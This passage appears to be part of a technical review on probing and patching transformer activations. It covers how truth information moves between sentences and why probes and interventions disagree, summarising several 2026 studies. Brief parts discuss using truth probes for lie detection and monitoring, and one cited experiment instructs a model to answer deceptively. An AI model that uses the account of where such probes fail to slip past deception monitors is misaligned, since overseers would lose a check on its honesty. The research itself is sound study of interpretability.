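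Large models do use such relays. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and the place where the model answers. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directed up to 15.8 per cent of its attention to the question. With filler, it directed 3 or 4 per cent to the question at the same layer and 13 to 18 per cent to the filler, which was itself attending to the question. In a task that required adding a number to a remembered fact, Brauer and colleagues replaced what the model had stored at 100 dots with what it had stored there for a different question. The other question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions. Blocking only the answer position from attending to the question would have left this relay intact.

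A complete block puts every token after the first sentence into $B$, in all layers up to the probed layer. Later activations then can't depend on the first sentence's words, because the later tokens start as embeddings of their own words and can't attend to the first sentence in any of these layers. This is why blocking removed every trace of the altered sentence in Rubin and colleagues' random networks. At most, the first sentence's length could affect later activations by changing the later tokens' positions.

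In a crossed design, a complete block can't show whether words or a truth value moved between the sentences. The remaining text carries no information about the label, so accuracy must fall to 50 per cent in either case. Complete blocks are more informative when the researcher can't balance the data. If a probe scores 77 per cent both before and after the block, its accuracy didn't depend on the first sentence. If its score falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the researcher should retrain it on blocked activations, since some of the fall may come from applying the old probe to unfamiliar inputs. A retrained score of 77 per cent would mean that leakage alone can produce that score.

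Partial blocks can help show whether the content of a sentence or its truth value is moving. In the city text, the researcher can hide the words of the first sentence from all later tokens but leave its full stop visible. If the probe still works, its information passed through that full stop, which may hold the names as well as the truth value. A more selective method is to block only some layers. Suppose the truth of the Chicago sentence isn't readable at any of its tokens until layer 12. The researcher can then hide the whole sentence from later tokens in layer 13 and above, so that names can still move in the first 12 layers but a truth value that forms later can't. If the probe still works, it is probably reading a comparison that the model made in the second sentence from names that arrived early. This inference assumes that the probe found the layer where truth first appears, but truth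 may appear earlier in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### What recent experiments found

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* applies a linear probe to part of the model's own answer to predict whether the answer is right. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of South Carolina?" might reply "It is Columbia", and the probe is applied at "Columbia". For a probe at layer $k$, the experimenters cut attention from all later tokens to the key words of the question ("capital" and "South Carolina") in layers 1 to $k$, so the question mark and the start of the answer couldn't pass information from those words to the probed token. They tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions.

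*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* calls an answer *question-anchored* if the block flips the probe's classification and *answer-anchored* if it doesn't. The probe's probabilities changed substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones, but the definition guarantees part of that difference. Other tests provide better evidence. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect. Running the model on the answer alone again changed the probabilities substantially only for question-anchored answers. Replacing the question's subject with one from another question also flipped far more classifications for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones.

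Counting flips can still mislead. If the block pushes the probe's scores towards "wrong", answers already classified as wrong can't flip, even if that classification depended on the question. This might contribute to the paper's finding that question-anchored answers are more often correct. The problem affects the replacement test less because that test used only correct answers. In the city texts, a probe cut off from the first sentence would repeat its earlier classification about half the time by chance, so the change in its score is a better measure than the number of flips. The information that moved from question to answer was presumably content, since a question has no truth value.

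Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, blocked attention to an instruction instead. They prompted Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 models to judge whether a short text was, for example, grammatical or sensible, and to answer "yes" or "no". They used linear probes to predict the correct judgement from the tokens of the judged text and, separately, from the tokens of the model's reply. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

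| Tokens that could no longer read the instruction | Correct answers | Probe on the judged text | Probe on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tokens | −58.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| The judged text only | −4.0 | −0.8 | Not stated |

The models answered about 66 per cent of the items correctly before the complete block and only about 8 per cent after it. Guessing "yes" or "no" would score 50 per cent, which suggests that the models mostly stopped giving one-word answers. Yet the probe on the reply lost only 3 points in predicting the correct judgement when the reply had no access to the instruction, so it was probably not just detecting the word "yes" or "no".

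This comes close to the two-sentence problem, because the label concerns an earlier text and the probe reads later tokens. Information about the judgement also peaked at a slightly earlier layer in the judged text (around layer 15) than in the reply (around layer 17), as expected if it moved from the text to the reply. But Waldis and colleagues did not block attention from the reply to the judged text. Doing so would have shown how much of the reply's signal came from that text, and blocking attention at different layers might have shown whether the judgement or only the words had moved.

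A third experiment tests when an unstated property of a text arrives at a later token. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage in one of 20 languages and a table matching languages to symbols, then asked for the symbol for the passage's language, which the passage never names. Mazaheri replaced activations at the end of the prompt with ones from a text in another language. A fixed linear map then converted the activation a few layers later into a ranking of vocabulary words, and Mazaheri measured how high the other language's name ranked.

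The replacement worked best around layer 39 of 64. On a logarithmic scale of rank, its effect there was 25 to 38 times as large as at any tested layer before the window from about layer 36 to 45, depending on which texts supplied the replacements. Allowing for sampling error, the lowest estimate was 17 times. Replacing only the attention output at layer 39 produced 85 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole vector, while the feed-forward output had an effect in the opposite direction. The sharp peak disappeared on a percentile scale, which barely distinguishes between ranks near the top.

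Mazaheri patched activations but didn't block attention, so the experiment shows where the language information arrives but not how it gets there. Patching the last twelve tokens of the passage moved almost nothing to the answer position, perhaps because evidence of the language is spread over the whole passage. The effect of replacements at layer 33 had also vanished by the later layers, while about half the effect of those at layer 36 survived. Mazaheri favours the explanation that the model attended to the original passage again and restored the right language. Blocking attention to the passage after an early replacement would test that, but Mazaheri didn't try this.

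### Fetching information when the question comes

In Mazaheri's experiment, the model seems to have moved much more information about the language when the task required it. When the prompt asked only whether the passage contained a question mark, the attention output at layer 39 had about a sixteenth of the effect. Some information still arrived, since a linear probe could identify the language 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for shuffled labels.

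This suggests that the model may leave information about the Chicago sentence's truth at that sentence and retrieve it only when a later question requires it, instead of moving it to the other sentence. Studies of how models keep track of facts stated in a text provide evidence for this kind of retrieval.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a 12-layer transformer on texts that list coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle"), assign an item to each shape ("the circle is item A"), and ask which item is red. They blocked attention between pairs of tokens to see which links the model needed, and trained probes to see what each token held. The model trained only on text worked as follows:

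1. "Red" in the question attends to "red" in the list and copies its position, the first pair.
2. "Circle" in the assignments attends to "circle" in the list and also copies its position. "Item A" then copies that position from "circle".
3. The answer token copies the position from the question, looks for the item with the same position, and finds item A.

Only positions, which act as pointers, moved between these tokens. Probes could read these positions at each step but couldn't read the colour at the shape tokens, and the model didn't need any attention link between colours and shapes. After further training with images in place of the written list, models did copy the colour to the shape token and needed that link to do so. The same architecture can therefore learn either strategy. Buzeta and colleagues used only probes to make this comparison in larger Qwen models. Colours were less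 readable at the shape tokens in text-only versions than in versions also trained on images.

Pretrained models also move pointers in ordinary sentences. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, used texts in which box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, followed by an instruction to swap them and a question about one box. Gemma-2-9B did not seem to update its record as soon as it read the instruction. Patching the full stop after the instruction, where the new contents should then have been available, had a weaker effect than patching the colon where the model was about to answer, and it affected mainly the box in the question. Information about the boxes passed through tokens in between, while in later layers the object came directly from its original mention.

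Oh and Demberg also identified a group of attention heads that seems to locate the relevant box. They took these heads' attention weights from a second text, which required a different box, and applied them to the original text. The score of the object in the newly selected box rose by 6.79, while the score of an object that appeared only in the second text rose by 0.26. So the weights carried the box's location rather than the object itself. The details varied between models, and the heads in the smallest one, with 3 billion parameters, didn't specialize in the same way.

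*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar result for CodeLlama-13B. Probes could decode the contents of the box in the current query, but not the contents of every box at once. Other probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so some information was present but not organised by box.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters with randomly assigned traits, such as patient or brave. At the full stops in one character's description, a probe could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. It used almost unrelated directions for the two (their weights had a correlation of 0.11), so a probe trained only on the current character's trait would probably have missed the previous one's. But when the model had to say whether anyone in a list was tall, it relied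 on the tall character's own tokens, not on the copy at the next character's tokens.

For the city texts, this is another reason to train a new probe at the second full stop instead of reusing a direction learned from single sentences. None of these studies tested truth, which a model might carry forward for a different reason. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis proposes that a falsehood may help predict further falsehoods, while a box's contents don't help predict an unrelated sentence.

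### What a probe between the sentences should show

One could train two linear probes for the first sentence's truth on crossed city texts that end with "The first statement is:", one at the second full stop and one at the final colon. If the model retrieves that truth value only when prompted for it, the probe at the second full stop should perform at chance and the probe at the colon should succeed.

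Two blocks can then show how the truth value reached the colon. One hides the first sentence from only the second sentence, and the other hides it from only the question, which includes the final colon. In the table, "yes" means the probe does better than chance.

| What the model does | Second full stop | Colon | Colon, first sentence hidden from the second | Colon, first sentence hidden from the question |
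|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the truth only when asked | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carries the truth to the second full stop, and the question reads it there | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carries the truth to the second full stop, but the question reads the first sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can use either route | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column needs careful interpretation because the model could also carry the names forward and compare them at the colon. Blocking by depth, or holding out cities and countries from the probe's training data, would help test for this. As before, chance-level accuracy at the second full stop rules out only a truth value that a linear probe can read.

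A useful variation is to put the question at the start of the text. The model could then compute the answer while processing the text, so a probe at the second full stop might succeed only in this version. Waldis and colleagues' partial block suggests the difference may be small, since hiding the instruction from the judged text lowered the probe's score by only 0.8 points. But they probed the tokens of the judged text itself, and the effect could be larger at a later, unrelated sentence.

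Retrieval on demand would also affect lie detection. A probe at the model's reply to "Did you lie?" might work well because the question caused the model to retrieve information about its earlier answer. That information could be missing at the full stops between the answer and the reply, so success at the reply wouldn't justify using a probe to monitor a conversation in which nobody has asked the question.

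## Cases where probing and patching disagree

A probe at the second full stop could predict the truth of the Chicago sentence with 95 per cent accuracy in a crossed design, even though patching that full stop doesn't change the model's answer. The patch could also change the answer when the probe is close to chance. Studies that probed and patched the same activations have found both kinds of mismatch. Few of them concern truth, so whether their findings apply to it depends on why the methods disagreed. Some causes follow from how transformers work and apply to truth as well, while others may be particular to the task.

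Compensation and subspace illusions, described earlier, can mislead a patch. There are four other common causes:

| Cause | What it would mean at the second full stop | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reads the signal | The truth value arrives there, but later tokens don't take it | Patch every token that holds it, at several layers |
| Many tokens hold the signal | Later tokens can get the truth value elsewhere | Patch those tokens together |
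| The model has already used it | Later tokens took the truth value in an earlier layer | Patch earlier layers |
| The probe reads the wrong direction | The model uses a truth signal, but the probe's weights mostly point elsewhere | Patch along directions fitted in other ways |

### A signal spread over many tokens

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, gave Llama-3.2-3B five worked examples of a task, followed by a new input. They used eight tasks, including capitalising a word ("cat" became "CAT") and repeating it ("cat cat"). A classifier that matched each activation to the nearest task average identified the task with 100 per cent accuracy at the last token of the final example, from layer 4 onward.

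They then replaced the vector at that token with its average from prompts for another task. The model never switched to the other task, whichever of the 28 layers they patched. Zeroing the vector at layer 14 did not reduce accuracy. This is less surprising given that four other examples were still in the prompt, and the model got 94 per cent of answers right with only three.

Patching every token of the examples at layer 8 worked much better. With vectors from the capitals task, the model capitalised the word in 96 per cent of 50 prompts whose examples called for repeating it. Patching only the examples' answers gave 94 per cent, and patching only their inputs gave 0. For three pairs of tasks, replacing up to seven of the roughly 19 answer tokens had almost no effect, replacing ten worked 10 per cent of the time, and replacing all worked 90 per cent of the time.

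This explains only part of the data. Across all 56 combinations of tasks, even the larger patch worked 16.7 per cent of the time on average, and only seven combinations reached 50 per cent. The larger patch also never worked between a task that capitalised words and one that capitalised them and added a full stop, so the patches may have carried the format of the answer rather than the task.

The study does show why a null patch at one token isn't evidence of leakage. The last token of an example belongs to an answer such as "CAT", whose form largely reveals the task, so a classifier there needs little information from elsewhere. At the first token of the new input, a classifier needs more. Four of the eight tasks drew their inputs from the same list of words, so a classifier using only the input could identify the task at most $(4 + 1)/8 = 62.5$ per cent of the time. The classifier reached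 83 per cent there at layer 12, so some of its information must have come from the examples through attention. Yet patching had no effect at either token.

Information about truth may be less spread out than the information used in these tasks, since Marks and Tegmark could change a model's true-or-false answer by patching single tokens, though those tokens were part of the statement itself.

### Patching too late or too early

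Some patches have no effect because of the model's architecture. There is no attention after the last layer, so information at the second full stop can no longer reach the token where the model answers. Patching the last layer's output at that full stop would therefore not change the answer, even if a probe could read the truth there perfectly.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something similar in a transformer trained to count black shapes in an image. The model divides the image into tiles and gives each one a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the others, and the model predicts the count from the CLS token's vector. The model has no causal mask, so any token can receive information from any other.

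Huang and Chang compared runs on two images that were identical except for an extra shape in one. They patched the token of a shape that appeared in both images, so its tile looked the same in each run, and separately patched the CLS token.

| Activation | Linear probe for the count | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape token, middle layers | Weak, improving with depth | Yes |
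| Shape token, final layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Above 90% | No |
| CLS, final layers | Above 90% | Yes |

They tentatively suggest that CLS takes the count from the shape tokens in the middle layers and has stopped doing so by the final ones. In the final layers, the shape tokens still hold the count, but it no longer has an effect. In the middle layers, the count is already readable at CLS, but the shape tokens keep adding count information, so they can undo a patch to CLS.

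The first row is stranger because patching worked even though the probe did badly. This may be partly because the probe had to distinguish ten counts, whereas the patch only had to change the model's answer from "one" to "two". A token could carry a rough signal that there are more shapes without carrying the exact number. In an image with three shapes, patching one shape's token into a version of the image with only that shape raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

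The city texts could also produce this mismatch. If only the names reached the second full stop, a linear probe there might stay near chance while patching the whole vector changed the answer.

In a language model, too, a classifier may be able to read information from a token after later tokens have finished using it. When Cheng and Zhang added noise to the first token of the new input, accuracy fell by 53 to 100 per cent in layers up to 14, but by at most 7 per cent from layer 16 onward. The classifier could still identify the task 71 to 75 per cent of the time in those later layers. By then, later tokens had apparently received whatever information they used from the first token. It is less clear that this included the task information. At layer 14, replacing that token's vector with an average from another task left 93 per cent of answers right, so noise may lower accuracy for reasons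 that have little to do with the information it removes.

### A readable signal that nothing seems to read

Of these experiments, the closest to the two-sentence problem uses multiple-choice questions. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B questions with four options on separate lines, followed by "Answer: (". They trained a linear probe to identify the correct option from the activations at the line break after the last option. When the first option is correct, the probe has to identify it from a position several lines later.

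Some of the probe's success could be leakage. A probe that detected only whether the last of the four options was correct could pick that option when it was and guess among the other three when it wasn't. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in any position, the probe's accuracy would be $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = 50$ per cent, twice chance. But Wong and colleagues report high accuracy in the middle layers. When they reassigned the letters without moving the options, the probe still identified the correct option's position in the list but no longer its letter.

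They then patched only the part of the vector that the probe reads, using a prompt with a different correct answer. This had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a strong effect at the final bracket, just before the model answers. So the model seems to work out which option is correct early on, and to connect it with a letter only when it has to answer.

The model may still use the early signal. In a separate experiment described below, the signal at each option's line break for whether that option was correct did influence the answer. Those signals were still in place when Wong and colleagues patched the last line break, so the model could have relied on them. Patching all of them together would help distinguish a signal the model doesn't use from one that is redundant with the others.

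Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) present what looks like a clearer case in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. Linear probes partly recovered each token's nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth) and the distance between two tokens in the nesting structure (0.35).

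Removing the two main directions of the distance probe did not reduce accuracy, while removing two random directions reduced it by 20 percentage points. Removing the depth direction also had no effect in the harder versions of the task. By contrast, blocking the closing bracket's attention to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random token instead lowered it by about 1 point.

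But the probes read the residual stream after the second layer, which is the last. If the removal also took place there, it came too late to affect attention. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine the attention weights. The weight on the correct partner, which had been about 0.98, then fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses this information. Some of the fall may be general damage, because even the smallest of these removals took out 8 of 64 dimensions. Still, the model may already have used the signal that seemed unused.

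These networks are tiny, and their task depends on finding a single earlier token. Judging whether Chicago is in Canada requires comparing two names with a stored fact, so we can infer little about truth from the size of the effects. The timing problem, however, applies to any transformer. A signal can also go unread because nothing ever used it. The untrained networks discussed earlier show that attention can leave information a probe can read without having learned to do so.

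### Probes that point the wrong way

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activation at the last token of their names. To test a probe's direction, they took the activation for one person's name and replaced its component along that direction with the component from another person's. If the model uses that direction, the decade of birth it predicts for the first person should change to the second person's.

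One study compared two kinds of probe with a direction found by searching for the largest correct effect on the output. The first probe was fitted with ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error, and the second with ridge regression, which also penalises large weights.

| Direction | Probe's error on its training data | Error after patching | Angle from the searched direction |
|---|---|---|---|
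| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Without any patch, the error in the third column is also 13.7. The most accurate probe's direction therefore had no effect, although another direction at the same token worked.

The reason is easiest to see if we describe the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which they vary independently. With $n$ examples and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the probe's weight on component $i$ is

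$$w_i = \frac{\text{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\text{cov}_i$ is the component's covariance with the label and $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance. Least squares has $\lambda = 0$. Suppose the model uses component A, which has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8 with the label, so its weight is 0.2. Component B does nothing and has a variance of only 0.0001, but in a finite sample it happens to have a covariance of 0.0001. Its weight is 1, five times as large. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, A's weight barely changes and B's falls to about 0.01.

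A patch along the unpenalised direction will then fail even though the probe responds to A. If the donor and recipient differ only on A, the patch moves the recipient 4 per cent of the way towards the donor along A ($0.2^2/(0.2^2+1^2)$). The rest of the change is along B, which the model does not use.

Testing a probe on new data doesn't always reveal that patching along its direction has no effect. On new names, the least-squares probe did worse than the ridge probe, with an error of 0.38 against 0.28. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence, least squares was about ten times as accurate as ridge on new data, and patching along its direction still did nothing. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its effect on intervention results. Too strong a penalty also made the patches worse.

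How far does this apply to truth? Truth probes usually classify instead of predicting a number, and the theory doesn't cover logistic regression. There is a direct link to the difference of means, though. If a share $p$ of the statements are true, the covariance between the activation $x$ and a label $y$ of 0 or 1 is

$$\text{cov}(x, y) = p(1-p)\,(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}) = p(1-p)\,\theta.$$

As the penalty grows, the ridge regression direction turns toward this covariance, and so toward $\theta$. The difference of means never divides by the variance, so it can't inflate a weak component this way. That fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the difference of means classified about as well as other probes but changed the model's output more. *MURANO* (2026), which introduces software for such experiments, repeated one of their interventions with a direction from city statements and their negations.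 Adding the direction to false statements covered 0.88 of the gap between "TRUE" and "FALSE" (0.85 in the original), and subtracting it from true ones covered 0.98 (0.97 in the original).

Two truth probes can also look quite different because of components that hardly affect their classifications. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied along fewer than 100. The ordinary angle between two probes only moderately predicted whether one would work on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.56$). A version of the angle that gave little weight to directions in which the activations varied little predicted this almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$).

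### When the patch works for another reason

A successful patch of the whole vector doesn't show that the probe found the right direction. In the birth-year experiment, the vector contained a direction that worked, but the least-squares probe's direction was almost at right angles to it.

Wong and colleagues' results are a more direct example. One prompt might list "white" as option (A) and "grey" as option (B), and a second prompt might swap them, with "white" correct in both. They took the vectors at the line breaks after these options in the first prompt and inserted them into the second, either at the same places in the list or after the same words. In each case, they replaced either the whole vector or only its component along a probe for whether that option was correct. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the first prompt's answer, "A".

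| Where the vectors went | Llama, probe's direction | Llama, whole vector | Qwen, probe's direction | Qwen, whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same place in the list | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| After the same word | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

In the second row, the vector for "white" was patched in after "white", which was correct in both prompts. The patch therefore had no difference in correctness to transfer, and patching along the probe's direction didn't help. Patching the whole vector still recovered about 70 per cent of the gap in both models, so it must have transferred some other information, perhaps the option's letter or place in the list. Someone who saw only a good probe and a successful whole-vector patch could easily have concluded that the model was using the signal the probe reads.

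The first row qualifies the earlier advice to distrust a single direction that works better than the whole vector. In Llama, patching the whole vector probably brought "white" into a line whose text was "grey", and this conflict may have disrupted the model. Changing only the direction for correctness avoided the conflict. Qwen showed the reverse, so neither patch is reliably the better test.

### Direct tests on truth probes

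Two studies tested truth probes in this way, both at positions where the model was about to respond. In Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), *Decodability is Not Causality*, the experimenters gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively. They used a truth direction that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, most of them inactive at any one time. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the probe's score is approximately

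$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. They then removed features and counted how many answers changed between "True" and "False".

| What they removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
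|---|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% | Not stated |
| 16 features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The first two rows suggest that the model used what the probe read, although the paper's title implies otherwise. Removing the truth direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, and so did removing the features that contributed most to the probe's score. Alignment alone failed to identify those features because a feature's contribution is its alignment multiplied by its strength. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5.

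It is less certain that the changed answers reflect truth. In one run on 800 statements, removing the 16 features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had initially answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which partly explains the imbalance. Its factual accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent, which, given these counts, means at least 70 of the 86 statements were true. We would expect this from removing a signal that marks statements as true. But the instruction to deceive may already have brought the model closer to answering "False" on true statements, in which case a general push towards "False" would have had the same effect.

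Tiwari and colleagues also found that the choice of penalty affects which features a truth probe weights most heavily. Logistic regression was at least 98 per cent accurate on its training data with or without a penalty, but the probe with the strongest penalty and the one with none shared only about 4 of their top 30 features.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian text. When a question took a falsehood for granted and asked about something else, the model answered as if the falsehood were true for 18 of 25 facts. A logistic-regression probe for truth was 77 per cent accurate at layer 10, but removing the probe's direction restored none of 25 suppressed correct answers. Removing the direction associated with the false word restored 11.

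Davide and Collovà conclude that the probe's direction had no control over the answer. But there is little reason to expect removing a truth signal to make a model more truthful. If the direction marks the presupposed claim as false, removing it takes away a reason to reject the claim. A better test would be to strengthen the signal, or shift it toward "false", and check whether the model then corrects the question.
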